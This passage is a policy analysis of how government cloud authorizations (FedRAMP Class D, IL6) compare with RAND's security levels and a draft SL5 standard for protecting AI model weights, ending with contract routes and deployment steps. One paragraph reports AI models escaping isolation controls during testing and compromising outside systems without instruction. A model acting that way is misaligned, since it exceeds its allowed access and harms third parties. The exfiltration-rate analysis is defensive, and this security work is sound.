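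A host with a Class D certification has thus covered one of the 41 measures at SL4 and probably parts of several others. It may still fall short of SL4, or even SL3, because each level also includes every measure from the levels below. Under SL3, authorized staff may read the weights file directly only on an isolated network, and other staff must use an interface that makes copying hard. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with capped output, 50 work with them directly on the isolated network, and 20 make copies. A host whose AC-6 entry is accurate but covers several hundred engineers would fail SL3 even though it holds one of the certificates mentioned under SL4.

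For SL3, RAND recommends keeping weights in a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data, and it names AWS GovCloud as an example. It also recommends that the machines storing weights run nothing that is less secure and serve no other organization. A certification for the whole region doesn't show that these conditions are met.

One SL3 rule bars third-party services from accessing the weights. Read literally, it would prevent a developer from uploading its model to a cloud host. RAND can't have meant that, since it accepts cloud storage elsewhere and lists deployment by a separate organization among the settings it considered. A more sensible reading comes from its supplier rule, which requires any company that could access the weights to have security equal to the developer's. The host would then have to meet the developer's target level itself, as would every company with access that the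 host relies on.

RAND doesn't place IL6 on its scale. An IL6 cloud is built for Secret information, so its authorization doesn't satisfy the Top Secret/SCI item at SL5. The cloud does supply several things RAND wants at SL4, including physical separation, close vetting of staff and an insider-threat program. RAND also recommends vetting investors and points to the foreign-ownership guidelines from DCSA, the agency that clears companies for classified work. IL6 helps here because DCSA will already have examined the host, though not a developer that only supplies the weights.

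### What compliance leaves out

The measures that neither authorization clearly requires are mostly designed to protect a very large, very valuable file. RAND's SL4 benchmark requires hardware that limits how much data can leave the protected system. In its example, the yearly limit is 5 percent of the size of the weights. The rules for the Secret network's access point set no such limit.

SL4 also requires confidential computing where it is available. The chip's protected area must generate the encryption key for the weights and keep it inside. It may run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers. It must also resist physical attack, which the versions for AI chips didn't do when RAND wrote in 2024. Ordinary disk encryption under SC-28 provides none of these protections.

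RAND also calls for four independent security layers at SL4, compared with two at SL3 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if it would still protect the weights after every other layer had failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the whole system fails the review. By this standard, the host, vendor and command in the earlier example might have only one layer if they all depend on the host's identity system. A control-by-control matrix records whether each control exists, but not whether two of them share a weakness.

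Other SL4 measures concern the organization. RAND wants a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of whom have dealt with state hackers. The team needs a veto over product decisions that would weaken security. It should also keep its monitoring logs where hardware prevents anyone from editing them, for instance behind a device that lets data travel in only one direction.

RAND suspects that standard cloud service can't meet SL4's isolation requirements, though "a more boutique service" might. The AI company's hardware would need at least its own room. An IL6 cloud is closer to that than a commercial region, but its federal customers can still share equipment, separated only by software. To claim SL4 for the weights, a host would have to put them on separate machines, even in an IL6 cloud.

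### The draft standard for SL5

RAND offered its benchmarks as a guide for security teams, not as a standard. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to write a standard and published version 0.1 in March 2026. The task force aims to let AI companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding they need it.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft is an overlay on the NIST catalog that FedRAMP and IL6 also use. For each control, it reprints NIST's text, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance. It covers only 43 controls, about a tenth as many as Class D, because this version is limited to work that takes years, such as constructing buildings, designing chips and setting up a vetting program. The full version is meant to build on IL6, but the mapping between the two was still pending in an unofficial copy of the draft marked as updated on June 4, 2026, and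 still numbered 0.1. *SL5 Control Catalog*, an undated web tool, also starts from IL6, then changes some selections and adds controls. For now, a reviewer who wants the exact difference between IL6 and SL5 has to work it out control by control.

The draft design has two zones. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any external network. It contains weight enclaves, which hold only the systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those that train the model or answer requests. Each enclave occupies a single building. Its AI chips run only signed code, and nobody may write and run code interactively there. Engineers can experiment more freely in the outer zone, where their programs can't access the weights. Two enclaves may not connect directly over a network, so transfers above the output limit require an encrypted drive.

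The draft's physical rules resemble those for rooms where the government handles SCI. They require shielding similar to a steel cabinet around the racks that process the weights, because equipment leaks radio signals that a spy can analyze. The shielding must reduce those signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. At least two authorized people must be present in the protected area at all times.

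IL6 is stronger in some respects. Staff at an IL6 cloud have government clearances, while the draft relies on records a company can lawfully obtain and a private questionnaire modeled on the government's form. DISA and DCSA examine an IL6 cloud, while the draft would let a company's own security chief approve its facility. Thiergart and colleagues list both the vetting and the approval as open questions. A cleared host that adopted the draft's technical rules might therefore protect the weights better than a developer that followed only the draft.

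### One control number, different strengths

The shared catalog makes the two sets of rules look more alike than they are. SC-7(21), for example, requires an organization to isolate system components that support certain functions, but leaves blanks for both the components and the functions. A cloud host could specify "billing servers" and "payment processing", while Thiergart and colleagues specify the weight enclaves and every operation that needs direct access to the weights. The cloud host and an organization following that proposal could both accurately mark SC-7(21) as implemented, even if the cloud host left its model store on a general network.

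Some of the difference lies outside the blanks. SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, has only one blank, for how often to test, and the draft doesn't fill it in. The draft's most distinctive requirement, a hardware limit on outgoing data, appears in the guidance to that control, so someone who copied only the draft's values into a matrix would leave it out.

The table compares eight controls. FedRAMP now lets the provider fill in most blanks, and the classified overlay could strengthen several of the IL6 entries. A reviewer should therefore check the provider's choices and the overlay for the system being reviewed.

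| Control | Class D | IL6 | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2), dual authorization | Not in the baseline | Depends on the classified overlay | Two people approve sensitive operations on weights, and one must be a specially vetted custodian |
| CM-7(5), authorized software | Servers run only listed programs | Same control | Enclaves run only tested, signed code |
| PS-3, personnel screening | The provider screens staff before granting access | US citizens with at least a Secret clearance | Private vetting in five tiers, repeated every 13 to 18 months |
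| SC-7, boundary protection | The provider monitors and controls outside connections | Users connect through the Secret network's access point | No outside connections |
| SC-7(10), exfiltration prevention | The provider prevents and tests for it | An official also approves transfers to less classified networks | Hardware caps the rate at which data leaves |
| SC-7(21), isolation of components | The provider generally chooses what to isolate | The host separates the whole cloud from commercial systems | Each weight enclave is isolated in one building |
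| SC-8(1), encryption in transit | Federally validated encryption for agency data | NSA-approved algorithms for Secret traffic on outside lines | Encryption between chips, and two encryptors from different makers between buildings |
| SC-49, separation by hardware | Not in the baseline | Depends on the classified overlay | The AI chip blocks the server around it from reading its memory |

At IL6, the largest improvements over Class D are in staffing and outside connections, which protect any file on the system. The draft adds the most protection inside the data center, against an intruder or corrupt administrator who is already past those defenses. For example, an administrator with full control of a server could normally read the weights from the attached chips, but the draft's SC-49 entry would require the chips to block this. A host can't meet that requirement by reconfiguring its servers,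 because chipmakers have to design the feature years in advance.

For SC-8(1), an IL6 host might provide stronger protection than the draft requires. The draft accepts encryptors that meet FIPS 140-3 Level 3, the third of four federal grades, but Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that government agencies and their contractors can obtain NSA-certified encryptors built to a higher standard.

### What a bandwidth limit costs users

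RAND and the SL5 Task Force both want hardware to limit outgoing data, for example with a cable that can't carry more than a set amount. An intruder who controls every server still can't raise that limit through software. The limit doesn't affect incoming data, so the procurement analyst could upload a large folder as usual, and only the summary sent back would be subject to the limit.

The one-terabyte model from the earlier example contains 8 trillion bits. Dividing that number by the connection's speed gives the shortest time in which anyone could copy the model over the connection. The speed also limits how many users can receive answers at once. The table assumes six bytes per word, no overhead, and 40 words a second for each user.

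| Outgoing limit | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Text per second | Users receiving text at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 208 million words | 5.2 million |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 20,800 words | 520 |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 2,080 words | 52 |
| 12.7 kilobits per second | 20 years | 264 words | 6 |

The last row applies RAND's 5 percent example for SL4 to this model. In the first row, the thief could finish within the 15 minutes that a Class D provider has to report a serious incident.

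A limit of 100 kilobits per second is less severe than it sounds, because people spend much more time reading answers than receiving them. It would carry 600,000 answers of 300 words each in a day if they were spread evenly. That is probably enough for a single command that summarizes documents, although some users would have to wait at busy times. Images and audio would use up the allowance much faster.

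An output limit gives less protection to a large service such as GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. If each of its first 1.3 million users received ten 300-word answers in an eight-hour working day, the service would need about 6.5 megabits per second. A thief using that whole connection around the clock could copy the one-terabyte model in two weeks. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some called them very useful and cheap, and others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Both views may be right for different services, because a limit's usefulness depends on how much text the users need compared with the size of the model.

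A thief could also get a useful model sooner than the table shows. Models often work reasonably well with their weights stored at lower precision, and part of a model may be useful without the rest. RAND therefore advises planners to assume that the "effective" size is at least ten times smaller than the file. If it is ten times smaller, the limit of 100 kilobits per second delays the thief by 93 days instead of 2.5 years. If ten enclaves each held a copy of the model and had that limit, a thief inside all of them could take a different piece from each and finish ten times sooner.

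Other facts favor the defender. A thief who fills the connection crowds out real answers, and users will complain. A thief who takes only a tenth of the capacity needs ten times as long, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that hosts reduce the data that has to leave by deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, or by combining results inside the enclave. A host that did this could set a lower limit without affecting what users see. The approach assumes that the model is much larger than its necessary output, and Thiergart and colleagues want other controls wherever that isn't true.

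The limit does not stop an administrator from carrying a drive out of the facility, or a competitor from training a model on the hosted model's answers. But it still works when nobody has noticed the intruder, while the log reviews and alerts in the example matrix all require someone to notice and respond in time.

### What developers promise for their own copies

A scale based on attackers also lets a reviewer compare the security of the government's copy with that of the developer's. Because a thief needs only one copy, a developer can't properly claim SL4 for a model if the same weights also run in a cloud that reaches only SL3.

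Developers' public security commitments are modest. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo compared two companies' safety frameworks from 2025. Google DeepMind planned to use SL2, which isn't meant to stop crime syndicates, insiders or states, for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI, by Nevo's account, committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have raised their targets since, and their actual security could exceed their commitments. But if they only met those commitments, a copy of the weights in a government region might well be safer than the developer's original.

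More recent industry statements support stronger security but don't always name a level. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a 2026 policy paper, proposes that governments require developers, companies that host models, and their customers to secure the systems they control. This requirement would cover a cloud provider hosting another company's weights. It would need a definition of "secure", because a system that is secure against a lone hacker may not be against an intelligence service.

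OpenAI also reports that during internal cybersecurity tests, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure, along with systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. SL4 and SL5 both depend on isolation, so a developer that claims either level should be able to show that someone has recently tested its isolation by trying to break out.

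Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, for contributing to the SL5 draft. According to the acknowledgments, contributing doesn't imply endorsement. Neither person's help commits their employer to meeting the standard.

Competition may explain some of the caution. Nevo argues that a company bears only part of the harm from a theft, and that it falls behind its rivals if it spends heavily on security and they don't. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) conclude in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the federal government must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. If they are right, the reviewer of a government deployment shouldn't expect the developer's own policy to set a high enough security level.

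When a developer claims a level, the reviewer should ask which model and which copies the claim covers, whether the company has reached the level or only plans to, and who checked. A claim about the training cluster is little evidence of how well the copy on a cloud host's servers is protected.

### Are the levels reliable enough to use?

The scale's main weakness is that it rests on judgment. Nobody has built a system at each level and counted the attacks that got through. RAND describes its feasibility scores as a rough center of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the 38 methods.

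Some details also look unfinished. RAND's SL5 benchmark lets up to 50 gigabytes a month leave an isolated network, or 60 percent of a one-terabyte model each year. The SL4 example allows 5 percent. The two limits aren't directly comparable, because several people must approve each transfer at SL5, but a reader would expect the higher level to have the lower limit. RAND also asks for a tamperproof enclosure that meets Level 6 of FIPS 140-3, but that standard has only four levels.

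These problems are a good reason not to treat the benchmarks as a checklist. But they don't make the government's baselines a better guide to theft, because the baselines contain no estimate of which attackers their controls will stop. RAND did find evidence that attackers had used the vast majority of the 38 attack methods it lists. Reviewers can also test some of the measures directly, which gives them evidence about a particular system even if the scale is flawed. For example, SL4 includes running software that tries to copy itself out of the protected system, and having a team start at the server and look for ways to get data out.

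If the levels are wrong, they may well be too lenient. RAND notes that most advanced state attacks never become public, so a list drawn from known cases will miss some methods. Nevo also expects AI to make less well-funded attackers more dangerous. As criminals learn to do what only states could do before, reaching SL3 can require more measures even if its definition stays the same. A developer that met the 2024 benchmark should check whether that benchmark is still sufficient before claiming the level today.

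SL5 may also be impractical for a model that has to serve customers. The draft allows no outside connections, and any terminal with network access to the protected information must be in a specially constructed area, so the procurement analyst would have to leave the office and work in a shielded room. The draft also calls for screening everything the model reads, including prompts, for hidden attacks, and having people review anything flagged. Thiergart and colleagues concede that current screening can't reliably catch a sophisticated attacker. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and Nevo later concluded that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a state's top-priority operation.

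The draft mainly covers a different use, in which an AI company runs its most capable models internally for research. For models that serve users, RAND proposes hardware modules that would hold the weights and answer requests but have no way to output the weights themselves. Banks and internet authorities protect their most important keys with similar devices, but someone would still have to develop a version for large models. Nevo suggests starting with small government pilots that run models without training them. These pilots could serve sensitive government users while engineers design full-scale facilities, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. A military command with Secret files would be a plausible early customer, since many of its users already work in controlled rooms on a separate network.

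Even a perfect SL5 facility would do little to protect the model in the example if the developer also sold it to the public from ordinary data centers. SL5 is worth its cost for a model that exists only in places with comparable protection. For a commercial model in a government cloud, the command and the developer would probably gain more from a few SL3 and SL4 measures: a short list of people who can read the weights file, a hardware limit on how much data can leave, and a second barrier that still works if the host's identity system fails.

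## Write weight protection into the authorization

Neither Class D nor Impact Level 6 clearly requires a host to take those measures, so someone has to put them in a document that the host must follow. There are five main ways to do this.

| Route | Who could use it today | Whom it would bind | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A NIST overlay for AI systems | Anyone willing to work from an outline | Nobody, until an agency or contract adopts it | Staff time |
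| Section 1513 of the 2026 defense authorization act | Nobody, until the Defense Department writes the rules | Defense contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI | Compliance work along the whole supply chain |
| A separate rating for the weights | Any agency or cloud host | The host, for the copy in its assessment scope | Little at Class D, more at lower classes |
| National security designation | The government, for systems that fit the legal definition | Whoever runs those systems | Cleared staff and slower updates |
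| High-security AI data centers | Nobody | The company or agency that runs the site | Tens of billions of dollars |

### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST has been planning a series of AI overlays since 2025. In October 2026 it renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS, after an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so a search for the documents should include both names. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists model weights among the components the series will address.

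The most relevant overlay is the one for AI developers. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, it would match catalog controls to the security-critical model files and practices in two other NIST documents. It was still a proposal on October 20, and the series is running late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft of one overlay early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, but in a January outline, NIST (2026) moved that target to the quarter ending in June. The project page listed no draft in late October. NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

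The January outline gives some idea of what to expect, although it covers organizations that use predictive AI, for example to screen résumés. It adds explanation to 11 sample controls and, for one of them, suggests how often to scan for vulnerabilities, but it doesn't change any of the requirements. The advice on AC-6 (least privilege), to consider giving each service its own identity and limiting service accounts to specific model files, would help protect weights. The advice on SC-7(10) would help less because it mainly concerns attackers who extract information by using the model, not an administrator who copies the file.

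NIST also assumes that the organization already has the moderate baseline, though it has asked for comments on that choice. A Class D host would therefore already have some of the additions, including SC-7(10).

A cloud host that runs another company's model could fall between the overlays, since it neither developed the model nor uses it in the ordinary sense. Hosts and developers can still ask NIST to cover that role. Even a finished overlay would bind nobody by itself, because NIST lets organizations borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them. An agency that doesn't want to wait can write a short overlay of its own and put it in the contract:

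> The cloud host is responsible for giving each service that loads the weights its own account and for limiting that account to the model the service serves.

### Section 1513 and other defense rules

Congress went further in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. The act requires the secretary of defense to develop a security framework for AI that the department acquires (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). It covers "numerical parameters (including model weights)", source code, training data and other components.

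The framework must address insider threats and theft. Security must be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risk of the technology "being stolen or tampered with". FIPS 199 does not require an agency to assess how large that risk is. The most capable systems take priority, and the strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems.

The department must then put the requirements into its procurement rules. They would apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under a contract or other agreement with the department, and they should fit the task each company performs. In the invented example, only the application vendor has a contract with the command. The rules would reach the host and the developer only if they made the vendor pass the terms down:

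> If the contractor or a subcontractor stores model weights under this contract, the contractor protects them at the level the department has assigned to the model. *Responsible:* the application vendor, and the cloud host through its subcontract.

The law sets no deadline for the framework, only for a status update to Congress. Crowell & Moring calculated in *CMMC for AI?* (2026) that the update was due by June 16, 2026. The department doesn't appear to have published a framework since then.

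The framework may take longer still because Congress wants it to extend existing programs, including the CMMC certification for contractors. CMMC started with a provision in the fiscal 2020 act and wasn't final until the autumn of 2025. In July 2026 the department halted its second phase, which was due to start in November, for a 60-day review. It kept self-assessments but dropped the planned requirement for outside certification (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors* (Singsit, 2026) attributes the halt to concerns about the burden on small contractors. The department was still reading industry's comments on September 9 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). If the AI framework relies on CMMC as it now stands,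 a host could end up assessing its own protection of the weights.

Several related measures are also under way:

- Section 1512 of the same act covers the department's own AI systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists unauthorized access among the risks that the resulting policy must address. A report on threats and security measures was due on August 31, 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*.
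- The department must finish a separate framework for assessing AI models by June 2027. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that it has to include security requirements.
- A bipartisan Senate bill would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* in October.

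For now, a mission owner can cite the AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide when asking an authorizing official to approve extra controls. The department issued the guide in 2025 to help programs adapt its risk management process to AI. The guide doesn't create a duty for a cloud host.

### A separate rating for the weights

An agency could start today by rating the weights as their own type of information. For the procurement tool, the ratings might look like this:

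| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement files | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Model weights | High | Moderate | Low |

The weights rate moderate for integrity because an altered model could falsify the summaries, which would do the same harm as altering the files. They rate low for availability because the host can get another copy from the developer. The high rating for confidentiality is harder to justify, since FIPS 199 requires harm to operations, assets or individuals. A military command could argue that a foreign government with the weights would use the model to find flaws in the command's networks.

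The 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) may provide evidence for that argument. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests are classified, but if the command can learn that its model is covered, it can cite that government finding.

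The effect of a high rating depends on the service. At Class D, the host already has the high baseline, so the rating adds no controls, but it gives the assessor a reason to ask who can copy the weights as well as who can change them. On a service certified only at Moderate, such as OpenAI's own, the rating could raise the agency's whole system to high and rule the service out. That agency might do better to leave its system's overall rating unchanged and require stronger controls on the model store alone.

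A rating doesn't change FedRAMP's rules on reporting incidents or repairing flaws, so the developer still needs contract terms for both.

> The cloud host is responsible for protecting the model store at high confidentiality once the agency's authorizing official approves that rating. The rating is high because a foreign government could use stolen weights to attack the command's networks.

### National security designation

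The government could go further by classifying certain weights, or by treating the systems that hold them as national security systems.

Classifying a commercial model would be difficult because the developer made and owns the weights. The government could commission its own version, which would at least count as produced for the government. Congress could also pass a law that covers privately made models, much as the Atomic Energy Act sets separate secrecy rules for information about nuclear weapons. Such a law could protect every copy of the weights, including those on the training cluster. But it would also stop the developer from selling the model to the public and shut out any employee without a clearance, so it makes sense only for a model that nobody plans to sell.

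Designating the system as a national security system is less drastic, but probably unavailable where it would add the most. Federal law defines these systems mainly by their use, for example in intelligence work, military command or weapons, or by the classified information they hold. Someone must use or run the system for the government, so the developer's commercial servers don't qualify. The law also generally excludes routine administrative and business systems, which probably rules out the command's procurement tool while it handles unclassified files. The tool qualifies once it handles Secret files, but designation would add little then because Impact Level 6 already applies the rules for national security systems.

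Congress could fix this by extending the definition to systems that hold the weights of models on the NSA's list of covered frontier models. The June order instead creates a voluntary program and rules out using it to require licenses for new models. Developers who take part can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. That access comes with requirements on cybersecurity and insider risk, so the order treats a developer's model as something the government must help protect. The order doesn't specify whether "access" includes the weights, but the terms agencies agree to could become a template for hosting contracts.

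> After the government designates the system, the cloud host is responsible for running every server that holds this model under the rules for national security systems, whatever files users submit.

### High-security data centers

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan proposed new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. Nevo proposes starting with a feasibility study by the Defense Department, the Energy Department and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They would determine whether existing buildings could be adapted, what a new one would need and who has the legal authority to run it. The government would own the full-scale sites and operate them through partnerships with companies, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories.

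Nobody can move the procurement model into such a building yet. A pilot site could be useful sooner, because Nevo would also use it in an emergency to house any model that turns out after training to need stronger protection than its developer can provide.

Nevo also wants the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every three months, including with an insider's credentials, which wouldn't require a new building. The Defense Department can already run penetration tests on Level 6 clouds, so it could include the model store in one. Even a single test by government testers is worth requesting, because ordinary commercial testers can't fully imitate a state's methods.

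> Every three months, the company or agency that runs the data center is responsible for letting government testers use a real administrator's credentials to try to steal the weights.

### What makes security rules work

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) examines how seven security regimes in US industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, succeed or fail in practice. It also draws on interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. It identifies four elements that a regime needs: an organization with the authority and expertise to run it, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or lost benefits for companies that don't comply. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied fully and security gaps were more common.

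Two principles also helped. Requirements should be proportional to a company's risk and capacity, and the companies should have a say in designing them.

Of the four elements, a NIST overlay supplies only requirements. Section 1513 has legal authority and can be enforced through contracts, but its verification is uncertain while the department reconsiders CMMC. A separate rating can use FedRAMP's existing assessors, although they will check only what the rating and the controls require. None of these routes has all four yet.

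Mitch and colleagues also compared four ways to govern AI developers' security. Their ratings are judgments, since none of the four exists in the form they describe.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Keeps industry's burden low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
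| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | High |

The second approach, extending FedRAMP to AI developers, is the closest to the routes above. It needs no new law, because the White House budget office could set it up through policy and procurement rules. But Mitch and colleagues would scale its requirements to the sensitivity of the data and the impact of the use, much as the current system does. To protect weights, the extension would also need a scale based on the harm from theft. Their mandatory approach comes closer, because its goals include protection against nation-states.

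### Objections and replies

Agencies could reasonably object to the cost and delay. The suspension of CMMC's second phase shows that complaints about burden can stop a security program shortly before it takes effect. Section 1513 requires the department to weigh better security against slower AI development.

But the complaints that stopped CMMC concerned small contractors, and few small contractors store frontier weights. A host also needs only days to list who can read the weight file, and a clause requiring it to report a theft adds almost no burden until a theft happens. Hardware that limits outgoing data takes longer, so an agency with an urgent need should start with the list and the clause.

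Stricter terms could also leave the agency with fewer suppliers. Mitch and colleagues warn that demanding rules in a voluntary program may keep developers away, and a large cloud host can easily refuse one military command. The developer has more bargaining power than the command because the host wants to offer the developer's model. But a developer that protects its own copies poorly may not want the government to set a standard the developer would fail.

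The third worry is that all this will produce more documents and no more security. Providers treated FedRAMP's old preset values as a target, and they could do the same with a row about weights. The best safeguard against this is to require a measurement, such as how many gigabytes of a dummy file got out.

Legal liability also encourages compliance. The law firm Freshfields describes a steady series of Justice Department settlements in 2025 with companies that had accepted cybersecurity terms in contracts without doing the work to meet them. A host that signs a specific promise to protect weights and then ignores it takes a similar risk. But a fraud case can begin only after someone discovers the failure.

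Developers may worry most about government control. After the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, a company might fear that security rules will become another way to apply pressure. An overlay or a rating carries little of that risk because it specifies how the host must guard the weights and gives the government no right to use, copy or change them. The contract can state that the government gains no such rights.

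The objection is much stronger against classification and government-owned data centers, where officials would decide who may work on a model and where it may run. In response, Nevo proposes developing the tools and facilities now without requiring anyone to use them, so they are available if a model becomes important enough. That is reasonable for research and pilot sites, but it leaves open who decides when a model is important enough. Congress should settle that before the government takes control of any private company's model.

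### Steps for a deployment that can't wait

If the command needs the procurement tool within a few months, it can't wait for NIST, CMMC or a new building. It can take these steps in order:

1. Ask the developer whether the weights are already public and which attackers it wants to stop. If the weights are public, the command can concentrate on its own data and on tampering.
2. Have the developer negotiate with the host first. Their contract is the only one that directly governs the file, and the developer can hold back the model until the host agrees to report thefts, limit access, allow tests and delete old copies.
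3. Rate the weights separately in the command's own ATO documents. If the command needs evidence beyond FedRAMP's requirements, it should try to get it through the developer's contract before making a formal demand of the provider.
4. Fix access before the file arrives. The host should settle the list of people and accounts that can read the weights, block large transfers out of the model store, and keep the decryption key somewhere its main identity system can't unlock.
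5. Test with a dummy file of the same size. An administrator should try to copy it out, and the developer should see how much left and how long the alert took.
6. Sign an ATO with conditions. The authorizing official should list every row that nobody has verified and set a date for finishing each one. The command should start with a small group of users, so that it can still shut the tool off if the host misses a date.
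7. Add a clause on future rules. It should name the section 1513 framework and NIST's developer overlay, give the host a fixed time to adopt them, and settle who pays.

If the host refuses the fourth or fifth step, the command can instead run a model with published weights. The summaries might be somewhat worse, but the only things worth stealing would be the command's own files. For routine procurement documents, such a model may be the better choice anyway.
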